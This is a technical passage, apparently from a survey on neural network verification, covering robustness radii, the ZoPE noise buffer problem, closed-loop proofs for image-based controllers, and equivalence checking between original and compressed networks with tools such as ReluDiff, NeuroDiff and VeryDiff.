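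The size of the input box is a likely explanation. Bisection first checks a change of 0.025, half the limit, and if it finds a failure there, it never searches a larger box. A smaller box narrows every unit's range and leaves fewer units unstable. MarabouOpt instead starts with the full 0.05 on all 784 pixels. The example network shows the same effect, since interval arithmetic settles any radius below 0.35 immediately, whereas Marabou's relaxation over the whole domain starts from a bound of 0.

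The other results fit this explanation. In the queries about the largest output, bisection changes only the limit on the output, so the box never shrinks. In the ACAS Xu queries about the smallest change, the radius restricts only one of the five inputs, so halving it helps less. All three queries that only bisection solved were about the smallest change. However, MIPVerify also starts from the full box and solved more digit queries than either Marabou method, so tighter constraints for each unit can evidently compensate for a large box.

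### How close gradient attacks came

Strong and colleagues compared gradient-based attacks with the true maxima on the queries about the largest output, and LBFGS came closest. They published the comparison as a scatter plot, without an average error. Some of the largest gaps occur where the true maximum is high. These cases matter most for safety, because a high maximum in the ACAS Xu queries means that the network strongly prefers the wrong advice.

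They did not repeat the comparison for the smallest failing change, so this experiment doesn't show how far attacks overestimate r\*. Salman and colleagues' certified distances give only an upper bound on the overestimate, because the true radius could lie anywhere between the certified and attack distances.

### Tools in 2026

Yuan and colleagues tested their new formulation on 100 verification problems of this kind, minimising the ℓ₁ change that produces a chosen wrong class. The networks had 40 inputs and a hidden layer of 160 units. They compared it with a standard formulation that used a single constant M for each unit, whereas the new one has separate lower and upper limits. MIPVerify already used separate limits in 2019, so part of the gain probably comes from a known improvement.

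*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reduces the repetition in bisection. When Marabou proves that a combination of active and inactive units cannot lead to a failure, the method stores that combination as a conflict. A conflict found at one radius remains valid at every smaller radius, because the smaller box contains no new inputs, but it may not hold at a larger radius. In the example, no failure within 0.3 of x₀ has the first unit active and the second inactive, but one within 0.4 does.

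This restriction limits how much bisection can reuse. After a query proves that a radius is safe, all later queries use larger radii, so they cannot reuse its conflicts. They can reuse conflicts only from queries that found a failure, and those searches stopped early. Across three tasks, including finding the robustness radius, Elsaleh and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 1.9 times over the same verifier without reuse.

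VNN-COMP scores verifiers on yes/no properties, so its results don't directly measure how quickly the best current ones would find r\*. Starting from an interval of 0 to 0.05, bisection needs nine yes/no queries to reach a gap below 0.0001. The queries closest to r\* are likely to be the slowest, because the margin there is almost zero and even a slightly loose bound is inconclusive.

Troxell and colleagues use this difficulty to test verifiers. They compute r\* with MILPs, then choose a radius just below it, which gives a property that is true but hard to prove. A verifier that returns "violated" must be wrong, so the test doesn't need a second verifier to detect the mistake. Their tests, which also include networks constructed to be provably robust, exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming error in popular verifiers. MILP solvers also round numbers, so a property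 tested at a radius extremely close to r\* could be wrongly labelled as true.

### What a robustness radius supports

A proven r\* applies to one input, one failure set and one norm, though it also implies bounds in other norms. The ℓ∞ size of a change is never larger than its ℓ₂ or ℓ₁ size, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.048 also rules out failures with an ℓ₂ or ℓ₁ size below 0.048. Converting in the other direction gives a much weaker guarantee. For an image with 784 pixels, an ℓ₂ radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/28, and an ℓ₁ radius R guarantees only R/784.

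The radius can also differ greatly from one input to another. The radii for the two digit images above differ by a factor of 48 on the same network, although each is the distance to one particular wrong class, and another wrong class may be closer. For a whole data set, researchers often report the share of inputs that are robust at a fixed ε, which *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines as true robust accuracy. If we know r\* for every image, we can calculate this share for any ε by counting the images whose radius is larger than ε.

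Some radii will be missing because the solver ran out of time. An average over only the solved queries could then be misleading, since these images may have unusually small or large radii. A lower bound for each unfinished image avoids this problem, because any ε below the bound is safe. But even a complete list of radii covers only the images in the data set, and a new image may lie much closer to a failure than any of them.

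## Placing a perturbation between two networks in series

A robustness radius covers the surroundings of a single image. A controller that steers from a camera needs a guarantee for every image the camera might take, and for small disturbances of each one. The noise buffer problem combines the two:

minimise g(f₂(f₁(x) + z)) subject to x in X and z in Z.

Here f₁ and f₂ are ReLU networks, g is convex and Z is a zonotope of allowed perturbations. Strong and colleagues pose this problem in the ZoPE paper. In the system they consider, f₁ generates the camera image for a given aircraft position, f₂ computes a steering command from that image, and z is sensor noise or deliberate tampering. The optimum is the worst steering command over all combinations of position and perturbation.

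Let f₁ be the example network on [−1, 1], let f₂(y) = ReLU(y − 0.5), and let z be any number with |z| ≤ 0.1. Suppose that large outputs are dangerous, so g(y) = −y. Without z, the worst output is 0.25, because f₁ never exceeds 0.75. With z = 0.1 and x = 0.25, f₂ receives 0.85 and returns 0.35. No x produces this output without z, so checking every x while ignoring z would verify an output limit of 0.3 that the perturbed system can exceed.

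### Generators joined to other networks

If z is always zero, the last affine layer of f₁ merges with the first layer of f₂, and the pair is one longer ReLU network. Katz and colleagues used this fact to prove that the taxiing aircraft stays on the runway. Their generator covers variation in the scene but not pixel noise. An earlier study searched for sequences of pixel noise that steer the aircraft off the runway. It found some, but it could not prove that a controller was safe, and it did not cover changes such as different lighting or skid marks. Katz and colleagues left the problem of combining scene variation with noise to future work, and the noise buffer problem is one way to state that combined problem.

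In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) joined a generator to a classifier rather than to a controller. They encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image as two lists of numbers. Moving along the straight line between these two points makes the generator produce images of a head that gradually turns. They asked whether the classifier, which detects attributes such as baldness, gives the same answer for every image along the line.

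The generator turns the line in its input space into a path of images with many bends. Any convex set that contains the first and last images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like a double exposure of two faces. A convex relaxation of the whole path therefore includes nonsensical images, and the zonotope methods that the team tested proved nothing. Their method, ApproxLine, cuts the path wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so that each piece stays straight through the next layer. To save memory, it replaces groups of short pieces with boxes.

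The generator had 74,128 units and the detector 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs, ApproxLine bounded the share of the path on which the attributes stay the same. Its upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and ApproxLine took less than 30 seconds. It also proved that at least 32 of 40 attributes never change as one head turns. The detector's "no beard" answer stayed the same on between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of a path that added a moustache to a face.

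Zonotopes succeeded on the runway despite failing here because Katz and colleagues split the generator's inputs into small boxes, each of which produces only a small range of similar images. ApproxLine would not extend easily to the noise buffer problem, because the pieces of the path are no longer lines once every pixel can vary independently.

All these proofs also depend on which generator inputs are chosen. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) proves that certifying a generator joined to a classifier is sound only if the verifier is sound and the set of generator inputs includes every change the claim covers.

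### How ZoPE bounds the problem

ZoPE splits X into boxes as before and propagates a zonotope through f₁ for each box. It then adds Z using the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all sums of a point from each set. For two zonotopes, this step is exact and takes very little computation, because the new centre is the sum of the two centres and the new generators are those of both zonotopes together. Finally, ZoPE optimises g(f₂(y)) exactly over the enlarged zonotope.

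On the box [0, 0.5], for example, the zonotope for f₁ is 0.625 + 0.125e₁, and Z is 0.1e₂. Their sum,

y = 0.625 + 0.125e₁ + 0.1e₂,

ranges from 0.4 to 0.85, so f₂ is at most 0.35 on this box.

For the other bound, ZoPE fixes x at the centre of the box and optimises over z alone. At x = 0.25, f₁ is 0.75, so f₂ can receive anything from 0.65 to 0.85 and can return 0.35. The two bounds meet after the same two splits as in the search without noise.

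| Part of X | Largest f₁ in the zonotope | Largest input to f₂ | Upper bound on the output | Attained at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.9375 | 1.0375 | 0.5375 | 0.1 |
| [−1, 0] | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| [0, 1] | 0.875 | 0.975 | 0.475 | 0.1 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

### The error that splitting X never removes

Propagating the enlarged zonotope through f₂ as well, instead of solving f₂ exactly, would take less computation, but some relaxation error in f₂ can then remain however finely we divide X. In the ordinary problem, this error vanishes because every zonotope shrinks towards a point as the boxes get smaller. Here the input to f₂ never becomes smaller than Z. Strong and colleagues call the remaining error a steady state error.

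The example above happens to hide this. Near the peak, f₂ receives inputs between 0.65 and 0.85, so its only unit is always active and contributes no error. Suppose we replace f₂ with

h(y) = ReLU(y − 0.7) − ReLU(2y − 1.5),

which is zero up to y = 0.7, rises to 0.05 at y = 0.75 and then falls. At x = 0.25 the input still ranges from 0.65 to 0.85, and now both units are unstable. The zonotope gives

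h(y) ≤ 0.2625 − 0.25y,

which is 0.1 at y = 0.65, twice the true maximum. As the box around x = 0.25 shrinks, its bound approaches 0.1 and not 0.05. A verifier that splits only X could run forever without proving that h ≤ 0.08.

Splitting the range of y at 0.75 removes the error. Between 0.65 and 0.75, the second unit is inactive and the bound is 0.05. Between 0.75 and 0.85, both units are active, h(y) = 0.8 − y, and the bound is again 0.05. This is why ZoPE needs an exact method for f₂. ZoPE can run its ordinary search on the enlarged zonotope if f₂ has few inputs, but Strong and colleagues suggest a MILP if it has many, as it does when y is an image.

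Each step of the outer search requires solving a complete optimisation problem. Strong and colleagues expect the running time to grow quickly with the size of Z and the complexity of f₂, which they say may limit the method's use. The ZoPE paper reports no measurements for the noise buffer problem, so we don't know how large a system the method could handle.

### Alternatives to the nested search

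One alternative is to treat z as extra inputs to a single network. The layers of f₁ then have to pass z to f₂ unchanged. If |z| ≤ ε, ReLU units can do this by computing ReLU(z + ε), which equals z + ε, and f₂ can then subtract ε. These units are always active, so they add no relaxation error.

The difficulty is that the combined network would have 132 inputs, four for the taxiing generator and one for each of the 128 pixels in its images. Halving every side of the input box once would produce about 5 × 10³⁹ boxes, instead of 16 with the generator's four inputs alone. Strong and colleagues mention this formulation but leave the comparison to future work. The large number of inputs matters less for a verifier that can also split on ReLUs. In the example with h, splitting on the second unit divides the range of y at exactly 0.75, so there is no need to split z. Splitting the four original inputs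 and the units of f₂, without splitting the noise, therefore seems promising, although this too needs testing.

Another option is to encode both networks in a single MILP. The perturbation needs no binary variables, only an equation y = f₁(x) + z for each pixel and limits on z, but it can make more of f₂'s units unstable. For example, the second unit of h needs a binary variable only when there is noise, because without noise y never exceeds 0.75 and the unit is never active. A single MILP also makes little use of the small number of inputs, and the MILP baseline was already much slower than ZoPE on the taxiing networks without noise.

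### Closed-loop proofs from 2024 to 2026

Research on image-based controllers has since focused on the joined networks without the buffer, so images vary only through the generator's inputs. Most of the effort goes into following the vehicle over time. Because the generator, the controller and the vehicle's motion repeat at every step, any looseness in one step enlarges the set of states to consider in the next.

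In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) identify two sources of looseness in the method of Katz and colleagues. The method combines a cell's extreme steering angles with its extreme positions, even if no single state in the cell produces both, and it rounds the result outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues include the equations of motion in the analysis, so each steering angle stays paired with the states that cause it, and they analyse several steps together before rounding. With two steps at a time, the region in which the taxiing aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 240.

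They then studied a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. A generator produces 32 × 32 images from the distance to the obstacle and four extra inputs. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. The controller acts 20 times a second, so the car moves very little between steps and rounding has a larger effect than the movement itself. Analysing one step at a time, they could not prove safety even for the easiest cell, where the car is far away and almost stationary, because rounding moved it one cell closer at each step until it appeared to reach the obstacle. Analysing three steps at a time, they proved 2,669 cells safe.

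Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled every cell of this greyscale benchmark. They first simulated each cell to look for failures, then computed forward bounds and refined them by splitting. For the remaining cells, they also worked backwards from a collision to compute which earlier states could lead to it. If the forward set at some intermediate time contained none of those states, the cell was safe. This backward step decided 3,774 cells, more than any other part of the method.

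| Verifier | Images | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | greyscale | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The times are not directly comparable, because Cai and colleagues do not specify their hardware. In the colour experiment, Akinwande and colleagues had analysed only three of the undecided cells. They also replaced the benchmark's attention network, which estimates the distance from the image, with a convolutional network that is easier to verify but less accurate. Its average error on new images was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for an attention network of the original size.

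These computations are large even though the images are tiny and the vehicle has only two state variables. They show that closed-loop proofs are possible at this scale, but perturbing each of 1,024 or 3,072 pixel values would make every step harder.

### Real images outside the generator's range

The main objection to all of these proofs is that the controller will see real images that the generator may be unable to produce. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. Akinwande and colleagues likewise say that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. Adding Z extends a proof to every image within Z of a generated one, but not to real images outside that set.

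One way to choose Z is to measure how far real images lie from the generator's range. Katz and colleagues computed such distances to evaluate their generator. They fixed the aircraft's position and heading at each real image's values and searched only over the two extra inputs. This restriction matters for a closed-loop proof because the nearest generated image overall might belong to a different position, and the proof would then compute the aircraft's motion from the wrong position.

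Their distances are Euclidean, however, and do not translate well into a box of allowed pixel changes. A distance of 1 could come from a single pixel, and a box wide enough to allow that change in every pixel would contain every possible image. The ℓ∞ distance would be better. If Z allows every pixel to change by the largest such distance in the data set, the enlarged set contains every image in the data set.

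Akinwande and colleagues' measurements give a rough idea of how wide the box would have to be. On simulated frames held out from training, the root mean square error per pixel was about 0.04 for the earlier taxiing generators and 0.03 for their own best. For the braking images, it was about 0.19 for the earlier generators, and 0.17 in greyscale and 0.12 in colour for their own. The largest pixel error in a frame is at least as big as its root mean square error, so the box would usually have to be wider than these figures, unless different values of the extra inputs gave a closer match. A buffer that wide might include perturbations that make the obstacle look further away, and the property would then fail, perhaps only because of images no camera would take.

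We can also start from the property and find the largest Z for which it holds. In the first example, an output limit of 0.3 holds as long as |z| ≤ 0.05. We then count how many real images fall within that distance of the generator's range. If we test 10,000 independently chosen images that were not used to choose Z, and all of them fall within the distance, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 3 in 10,000 images from the same source would fall outside it. This result is statistical, not a proof, and it does not extend to a different runway or to snow.

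A better generator reduces the distance Z has to cover. In most generators, the extra inputs have no clear physical meaning, so it is hard to tell which conditions a proof covers. Akinwande and colleagues instead train theirs on images labelled with physical quantities such as the lighting, and their proof covers a stated range of each. The proof even allows the lighting to change between steps more than it usually would in a real scene. With such a generator, Z would only have to cover noise and the generator's remaining errors.

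*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the extra inputs, so that each state produces exactly one 96 × 96 image. On four simulated control problems, the resulting bounds on how well the system satisfies its safety or goal property were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a conventional generator. Part of this gain comes from checking only one image per state, so the proof does not cover changes in lighting or weather.

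They also train the generator so that the controller responds to a generated image as it would to the real one. The controller's action differed by 0.013 to 0.025 on average, with actions on a scale from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. This suggests placing the perturbation after the controller. If the generator's errors could never change the action by more than η, a verifier could perturb the action, a single number, by up to η instead of perturbing 9,216 pixels. But the measured differences are averages over test images, and a proof would need an upper bound that holds for every real image. It would also need a new bound whenever the controller changed.

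## Maximising the difference between two networks

Engineers often deploy a modified copy of the network they tested. To fit a network onto a small device, they may prune it (remove weights or whole units), quantise it (store its weights with fewer digits) or distil it (train a smaller network to imitate its outputs). They may also retrain it on new data. After any of these steps, we would like to know how far the copy can depart from the original:

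maximise ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ subject to x in X.

The yes/no form of this problem is ε-equivalence, which holds if the two outputs differ by at most ε for every x in X. (Some papers use a strict inequality.) This form is convenient because the original network, including any faults it has, serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one.

Suppose the original is the example network f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 0.5), and the copy has lost the bias of its second unit:

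f′(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(2x).

The first units cancel, so f(x) − f′(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 0.5). The difference is 0 for x ≤ 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.25 and stays there until x = 1, so its maximum on [−1, 1] is 0.5.

### A convex function to maximise

The ReLUs make this problem non-convex, as they did the earlier ones. Strong and colleagues point out that maximising a norm, which is a convex function, is a second source of non-convexity. This second source would remain even if both networks were affine. For example, suppose their difference were 2x − 0.2 on [−1, 1]. Its absolute value is 1.8 at x = 1 and 2.2 at x = −1, but a gradient method started at x = 0.5 would climb to x = 1.

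Relaxing the ReLUs doesn't remove this problem. Minimising a convex function over a zonotope is a convex program, but the maximum lies at a corner, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the dimension. The ℓ∞ norm is still easy to maximise, because we can maximise and minimise each output separately with the formula for linear objectives. For the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms, finding the maximum over a general zonotope is NP-hard.

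### Bounding each network separately

ZoPE avoids the corners by replacing zonotopes with boxes. For each part of the input set, it propagates one zonotope through each network and encloses each result in the smallest box that contains it. Let the boxes have centres c₁ and c₂ and half-widths r₁ and r₂. The coordinates of a point in a box vary independently, so we can treat them one at a time. To make two numbers as far apart as possible, we push the one with the higher centre up to its limit and the other one down, which gives a distance of

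|c₁ − c₂| + r₁ + r₂.

A norm grows with the size of each coordinate, so ZoPE computes the upper bound by taking the norm of the vector of worst-case absolute differences, one for each output. For the lower bound, it runs both networks at the centre of the part of the input region being considered and measures the difference between their outputs.

Strong and colleagues demonstrated this on the image generator for the taxiing aircraft, which has four layers of 256 ReLUs, and a compressed copy with two layers of 128. They computed the largest ℓ₁ difference for a range of positions and headings, with an optimality gap of 0.1, and plotted the results as a heat map whose scale runs from about 10 to 20. Averaged over the 128 pixels, the largest difference is roughly 0.08 to 0.16 per pixel. They suggest retraining the copy where the difference is large, which seems a sensible use of the map. However,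 they give no running time and don't compare the method with any other, so the demonstration shows only that the computation is possible at this size.

The example shows why it might be slow. On [−1, 1], f ranges over [0, 0.75] and f′ over [−0.5, 0.5]. These ranges are exact, and yet the bound is

|0.375 − 0| + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.25,

two and a half times the true maximum. It compares f at x = 0.25 with f′ at x = 1, although both networks always receive the same input.

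Splitting the input set reduces the error, but slowly. For x ≥ 0.25, f(x) = 1 − x and f′(x) = 0.5 − x. On a piece of width w, each output varies by w, so the bound on their difference is 0.5 + w. The true difference is 0.5 on the whole stretch, so the search cannot discard any piece early. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it must cut the stretch into 12,288 pieces.

Much of this waste disappears if the two zonotopes share the input variables eᵢ and we subtract one from the other before computing any bounds. For x ≥ 0.25 the terms in x then cancel, leaving exactly 0.5. The search on the example finishes after three splits, into [−1, 0], [0, 0.25], [0.25, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. But the relaxation errors of the two networks still add up. On the undivided interval [−1, 1], the zonotopes give a bound of 1.8125 whether or not they share the input variable.

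### The exact problem

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. Their idea is to turn any question about one network into a comparison of two. Take a network N and a list of linear constraints on its input and output, and ask whether some input satisfies them all. Let v(x) be the largest amount by which x breaks any constraint, so that v(x) ≤ 0 exactly when x satisfies the whole list. ReLU layers can compute v, because they can take the larger of two numbers. In a slightly simplified form of their construction, the second network returns

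N(x) + ReLU(ε − v(x)),

with the extra term added to every output. The largest difference between the two networks' outputs is then ReLU(ε − v(x)), which is at least ε exactly when v(x) ≤ 0. An input that breaks the strict form of ε-equivalence is therefore an answer to the original question.

The other half of the proof must show that a counterexample has a short certificate. Teuber and colleagues use the input itself as the certificate, so their proof has the same gap that Sälzer and Lange found in the proof for single networks. The same repair should work here. Once we fix the activation patterns of both networks, their difference is affine, and for the ℓ∞ norm we can check whether a counterexample exists for those patterns by solving one linear program per output and sign.

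A single MILP can solve the problem exactly. It contains the constraints of both networks, with one set of input variables that they share. The objective needs some care. To minimise |d|, we could require t ≥ d and t ≥ −d and minimise t, but if we maximise t under these constraints it has no limit. We can instead add a binary variable β and require

t ≤ d + 2Mβ,  t ≤ −d + 2M(1 − β),

where M is an upper bound on |d|. If β = 0, then t can be at most d, and if β = 1, at most −d. The ℓ₁ norm needs one such variable per output. For the ℓ∞ norm, we can avoid them by solving two MILPs per output and taking the largest result.

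Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz published a MILP method of this kind in 2020, which later papers call MILPEquiv. According to Teuber and colleagues, it worked well on small instances, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 64 input pixels and 84 ReLUs between them, and could also find the largest radius around an image within which the two networks stay equivalent. Its linear relaxation is probably part of the reason it doesn't scale. If each of the four ReLUs in our example has its own triangle, the relaxation allows a difference of 1.4375, even though both networks use the same x. This bound is looser than the one we get by comparing the two exact ranges. The solver must then branch on several units to prove a bound that is obvious when we compare the second units directly.

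### Enumerating the linear pieces

Another exact approach divides X into regions on which both networks are affine. Teuber and colleagues built a tool called NNEquiv that does this one network at a time. It sends the input set through the first network and splits the set at every unstable ReLU, recording the linear constraints that describe each part. It then takes the input region behind each part and sends it through the second network in the same way. On a final piece, the outputs are c₁ + G₁α and c₂ + G₂α with the same variables α, so their difference is

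(c₁ − c₂) + (G₁ − G₂)α,

and linear programs give its largest ℓ∞ size. In the example, f cuts [−1, 1] at −0.5 and 0.25, and f′ adds a cut at 0. The differences on the four pieces are 0, 0, 2x and 0.5.

The first unit of f′ also switches at −0.5, where a cut already exists. If rounding had moved this point to −0.4999, there would be an extra piece of width 0.0001. A copy with slightly rounded weights produces such thin pieces at almost every unit. They increase the work and, worse, make linear-program solvers unreliable. In one case a solver returned very different maxima for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before. NNEquiv therefore uses exact fractions to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it.

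Full enumeration took 54,390 seconds on nine benchmark tasks. Relaxing some ReLUs with zonotopes, and splitting only when the relaxed proof failed, reduced this to 1,553 seconds. An idealised version that always stopped splitting at the right point would have taken 635 seconds, so a better stopping rule could save more than half of the 1,553 seconds.

They then compared NNEquiv with MILPEquiv on four copies of ACAS Xu networks, two retrained and two distilled into smaller networks, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of three hours. NNEquiv proved equivalence for all four in between 85 and 327 seconds. MILPEquiv finished only one, taking 320 seconds where NNEquiv took 109. MILPEquiv was faster on a pair of digit classifiers with 64 inputs and ε = 15, taking 20 seconds against 36. The team had chosen input sets that were hard for full enumeration, which if anything put their own tool, NNEquiv, at a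 disadvantage. NNEquiv was also much better at finding counterexamples. Across 900 pairs of networks and input sets known to contain one, it found 890 within two minutes each, while the better of two versions of MILPEquiv found 315. Some of these cases tested whether the two classifiers agree.

### Carrying the difference through the layers

A copy usually resembles its original, but none of these methods makes much use of that. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced differential verification, which uses the resemblance by pairing each unit with its counterpart in the other network. It bounds the difference between the two at every layer, before large errors can build up.

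Let a unit in the original have input s, and let its counterpart in the copy have input s′. Write w, b and w′, b′ for their weights and biases, zᵢ for the original's outputs in the previous layer, and δᵢ for the amount by which the copy's outputs exceed them. The difference between the two inputs is then

Δ = s′ − s = Σ (wᵢ′δᵢ + (wᵢ′ − wᵢ)zᵢ) + (b′ − b).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the rest adds the difference introduced by this layer. If the weights have barely changed, this added difference is small even when the values zᵢ are large.

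The next step is to pass Δ through the ReLU. Each unit of the pair can be active, inactive or unstable, which makes nine cases.

| Original | Copy | ReLU(s′) − ReLU(s) |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 |
| inactive | active | s′ |
| inactive | unstable | ReLU(s′) |
| active | inactive | −s |
| active | active | Δ |
| active | unstable | the larger of −s and Δ |
| unstable | inactive | −ReLU(s) |
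| unstable | active | the smaller of s′ and Δ |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and Δ |

The last row holds because ReLU never decreases and its slope is never more than 1. If the input rises by Δ, the output rises by at least 0 and at most Δ.

In the example, the two first units are identical, so their difference is 0. For the second units, Δ = 2x − (2x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both are unstable on [−1, 1], so the copy's output exceeds the original's by between 0 and 0.5. This unit enters with a minus sign, so f′ − f lies in [−0.5, 0]. The method finds the exact maximum of 0.5 in one pass, with no splits and no solver. This bound does not depend on the size of the units' outputs, which can reach 1.5 and 2.

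When a network is compared with itself, every δᵢ is zero at every layer, so differential verification proves at once that the outputs are equal. Paulsen and colleagues also joined the two copies into one large network that computes their difference, and ran ReluVal and DeepPoly, two verifiers for single networks, on it. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly, which doesn't split the input, could not prove that the outputs were equal.

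### Intervals for the difference

ReluDiff bounds Δ with intervals whose endpoints are linear functions of the network's input where possible. For unstable units, it usually has to replace these functions with constants. If the final interval is too wide, it tests some sample inputs for a counterexample, then splits the input set and tries again. It chooses which input to split by estimating how strongly each one affects the difference between the networks, which can be quite unlike its effect on the output. An input with large weights hardly affects the difference if those weights are the same in both networks.

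Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks: the 45 ACAS Xu networks, three digit classifiers and a network that recognises human activity from a phone's motion sensors. They compressed each network by cutting its weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, ReluVal 413 and DeepPoly 322. For the input set of ACAS Xu property 4, ReluDiff took 47 seconds for all 42 networks and divided the input sets into about 66,000 boxes in total. ReluVal needed more than six hours and 66 million boxes, and left eight networks undecided.

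The failures were mostly on the largest digit classifier, which has four layers of 1,024 units. When every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 cases. The tolerance in that test was 1, for scores that typically lie between −10 and 10. The two single-network tools proved none of these cases. ReluDiff therefore did better throughout the comparison, but the other two tools were designed for different problems and neither is close to today's best verifiers.

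### Linear bounds and extra variables

Replacing Δ with plain numbers discards its dependence on the input, which later layers might have used to cancel errors. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, keep that dependence. For a pair of unstable units with l ≤ Δ ≤ u and l < 0 < u, the output difference lies between the smaller and the larger of 0 and Δ, so we can bound it by two straight lines:

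−l(Δ − u)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(s′) − ReLU(s) ≤ u(Δ − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation, with Δ in place of the unit's input. In general, Δ is known only to lie between two linear functions of the networks' input, and NeuroDiff applies each line to the corresponding bound.

For instance, suppose the original network computes ReLU(1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂) and the copy rounds the weights to 2 and −2, with both inputs in [−2, 2]. Then Δ = 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. ReluDiff keeps only this interval. NeuroDiff's lines are 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ ± 0.2, which enclose half the volume that the interval does and still depend on x₁ and x₂.

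After bounding the difference at an unstable pair, NeuroDiff can also represent that difference with a new variable d, which it treats as an extra input with known limits. If two units in the next layer both receive d and the output subtracts one from the other, the terms in d cancel. Without the variable, the verifier would treat them as two unrelated errors and add them. However, each new variable enlarges the matrices the verifier multiplies. A variable in a later layer also replaces all references to earlier ones, so adding too many can undo the benefit. NeuroDiff therefore introduces variables for only a limited number of pairs, starting with the earliest layers, where errors can grow the most.

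The paper follows these improvements through a small network with two hidden layers whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| bound each network, then subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| with linear bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| with linear bounds and a new variable | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Most of the gain comes from pairing the units in the first place. On harder problems, however, the refinements decide whether a proof succeeds. Paulsen and Wang repeated the ACAS Xu tests with the tolerance reduced from 0.05 to 0.01, on scores that run from −0.5 to 0.5. NeuroDiff proved 138 of these tasks, compared with 91 for an improved version of ReluDiff. (These are sums over the published table. The text claims a lead of 53 tasks, but the table gives 47.)

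On the large digit classifier, the two improvements depend on each other surprisingly strongly. With changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel, the improved ReluDiff proved an average difference of at most 3.80 in a single pass. Linear bounds alone reduced this to 2.39 and new variables alone only to 3.77, but using both reduced it to 1.30. This is probably because a new variable's usefulness depends on how tightly we can limit its range, and plain intervals give loose limits.

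### Differential zonotopes

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, apply the same idea to zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. It propagates three zonotopes together, one for each network and one for the difference. All three share the input variables, and the third also tracks the error variables that the first two introduce. A layer's weights and biases transform the difference exactly, according to the equation for Δ above.

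Six of the nine ReLU cases need no new error variable in the third zonotope. When one unit is active and the other is unstable, the only error is that of a single ReLU. If the original's unit is active, for example, then

ReLU(s′) − s = Δ + ReLU(−s′),

and the tool needs to relax only the last term. When both units are unstable and l < 0 < u, VeryDiff encloses the output difference in a strip with the slope u/(u − l), whose upper edge is NeuroDiff's upper line. A zonotope requires parallel edges, so the strip is wider than NeuroDiff's region unless l = −u, in which case they coincide. In exchange, each pair adds just one error variable, and errors can cancel in later layers without any rule for naming them.

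Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on pruned copies of ACAS Xu networks and digit classifiers. Some copies had been trained further after pruning. The table shows how many ε-equivalence questions each tool settled.

| Tool | ACAS Xu, proved | ACAS Xu, counterexample | Digits, proved | Digits, counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
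| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | not tested | not tested |

On ACAS Xu questions that both tools settled, VeryDiff's median speedup over α,β-CROWN was 15 times. The corresponding median for the digits is 517 times, but Teuber and colleagues warn that it may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80 per cent of its time there refining bounds for individual units. The number of proofs is a safer comparison. With only the third zonotope switched off, VeryDiff proved about a fifteenth as many of the digit questions, so its advantage comes from tracking the difference.

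In a separate test on the slightly different property that NeuroDiff checks, VeryDiff proved the property for 169 ACAS Xu questions, compared with NeuroDiff's 121, and for 457 digit questions, compared with 410. VeryDiff's median speed-ups over NeuroDiff were 43× on ACAS Xu and 4.5× on the digit questions.

On the digit classifiers, α,β-CROWN found nearly twice as many counterexamples as VeryDiff, probably because it uses gradient attacks. VeryDiff also splits only the inputs and isn't claimed to be complete.

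### When the pairing stops helping

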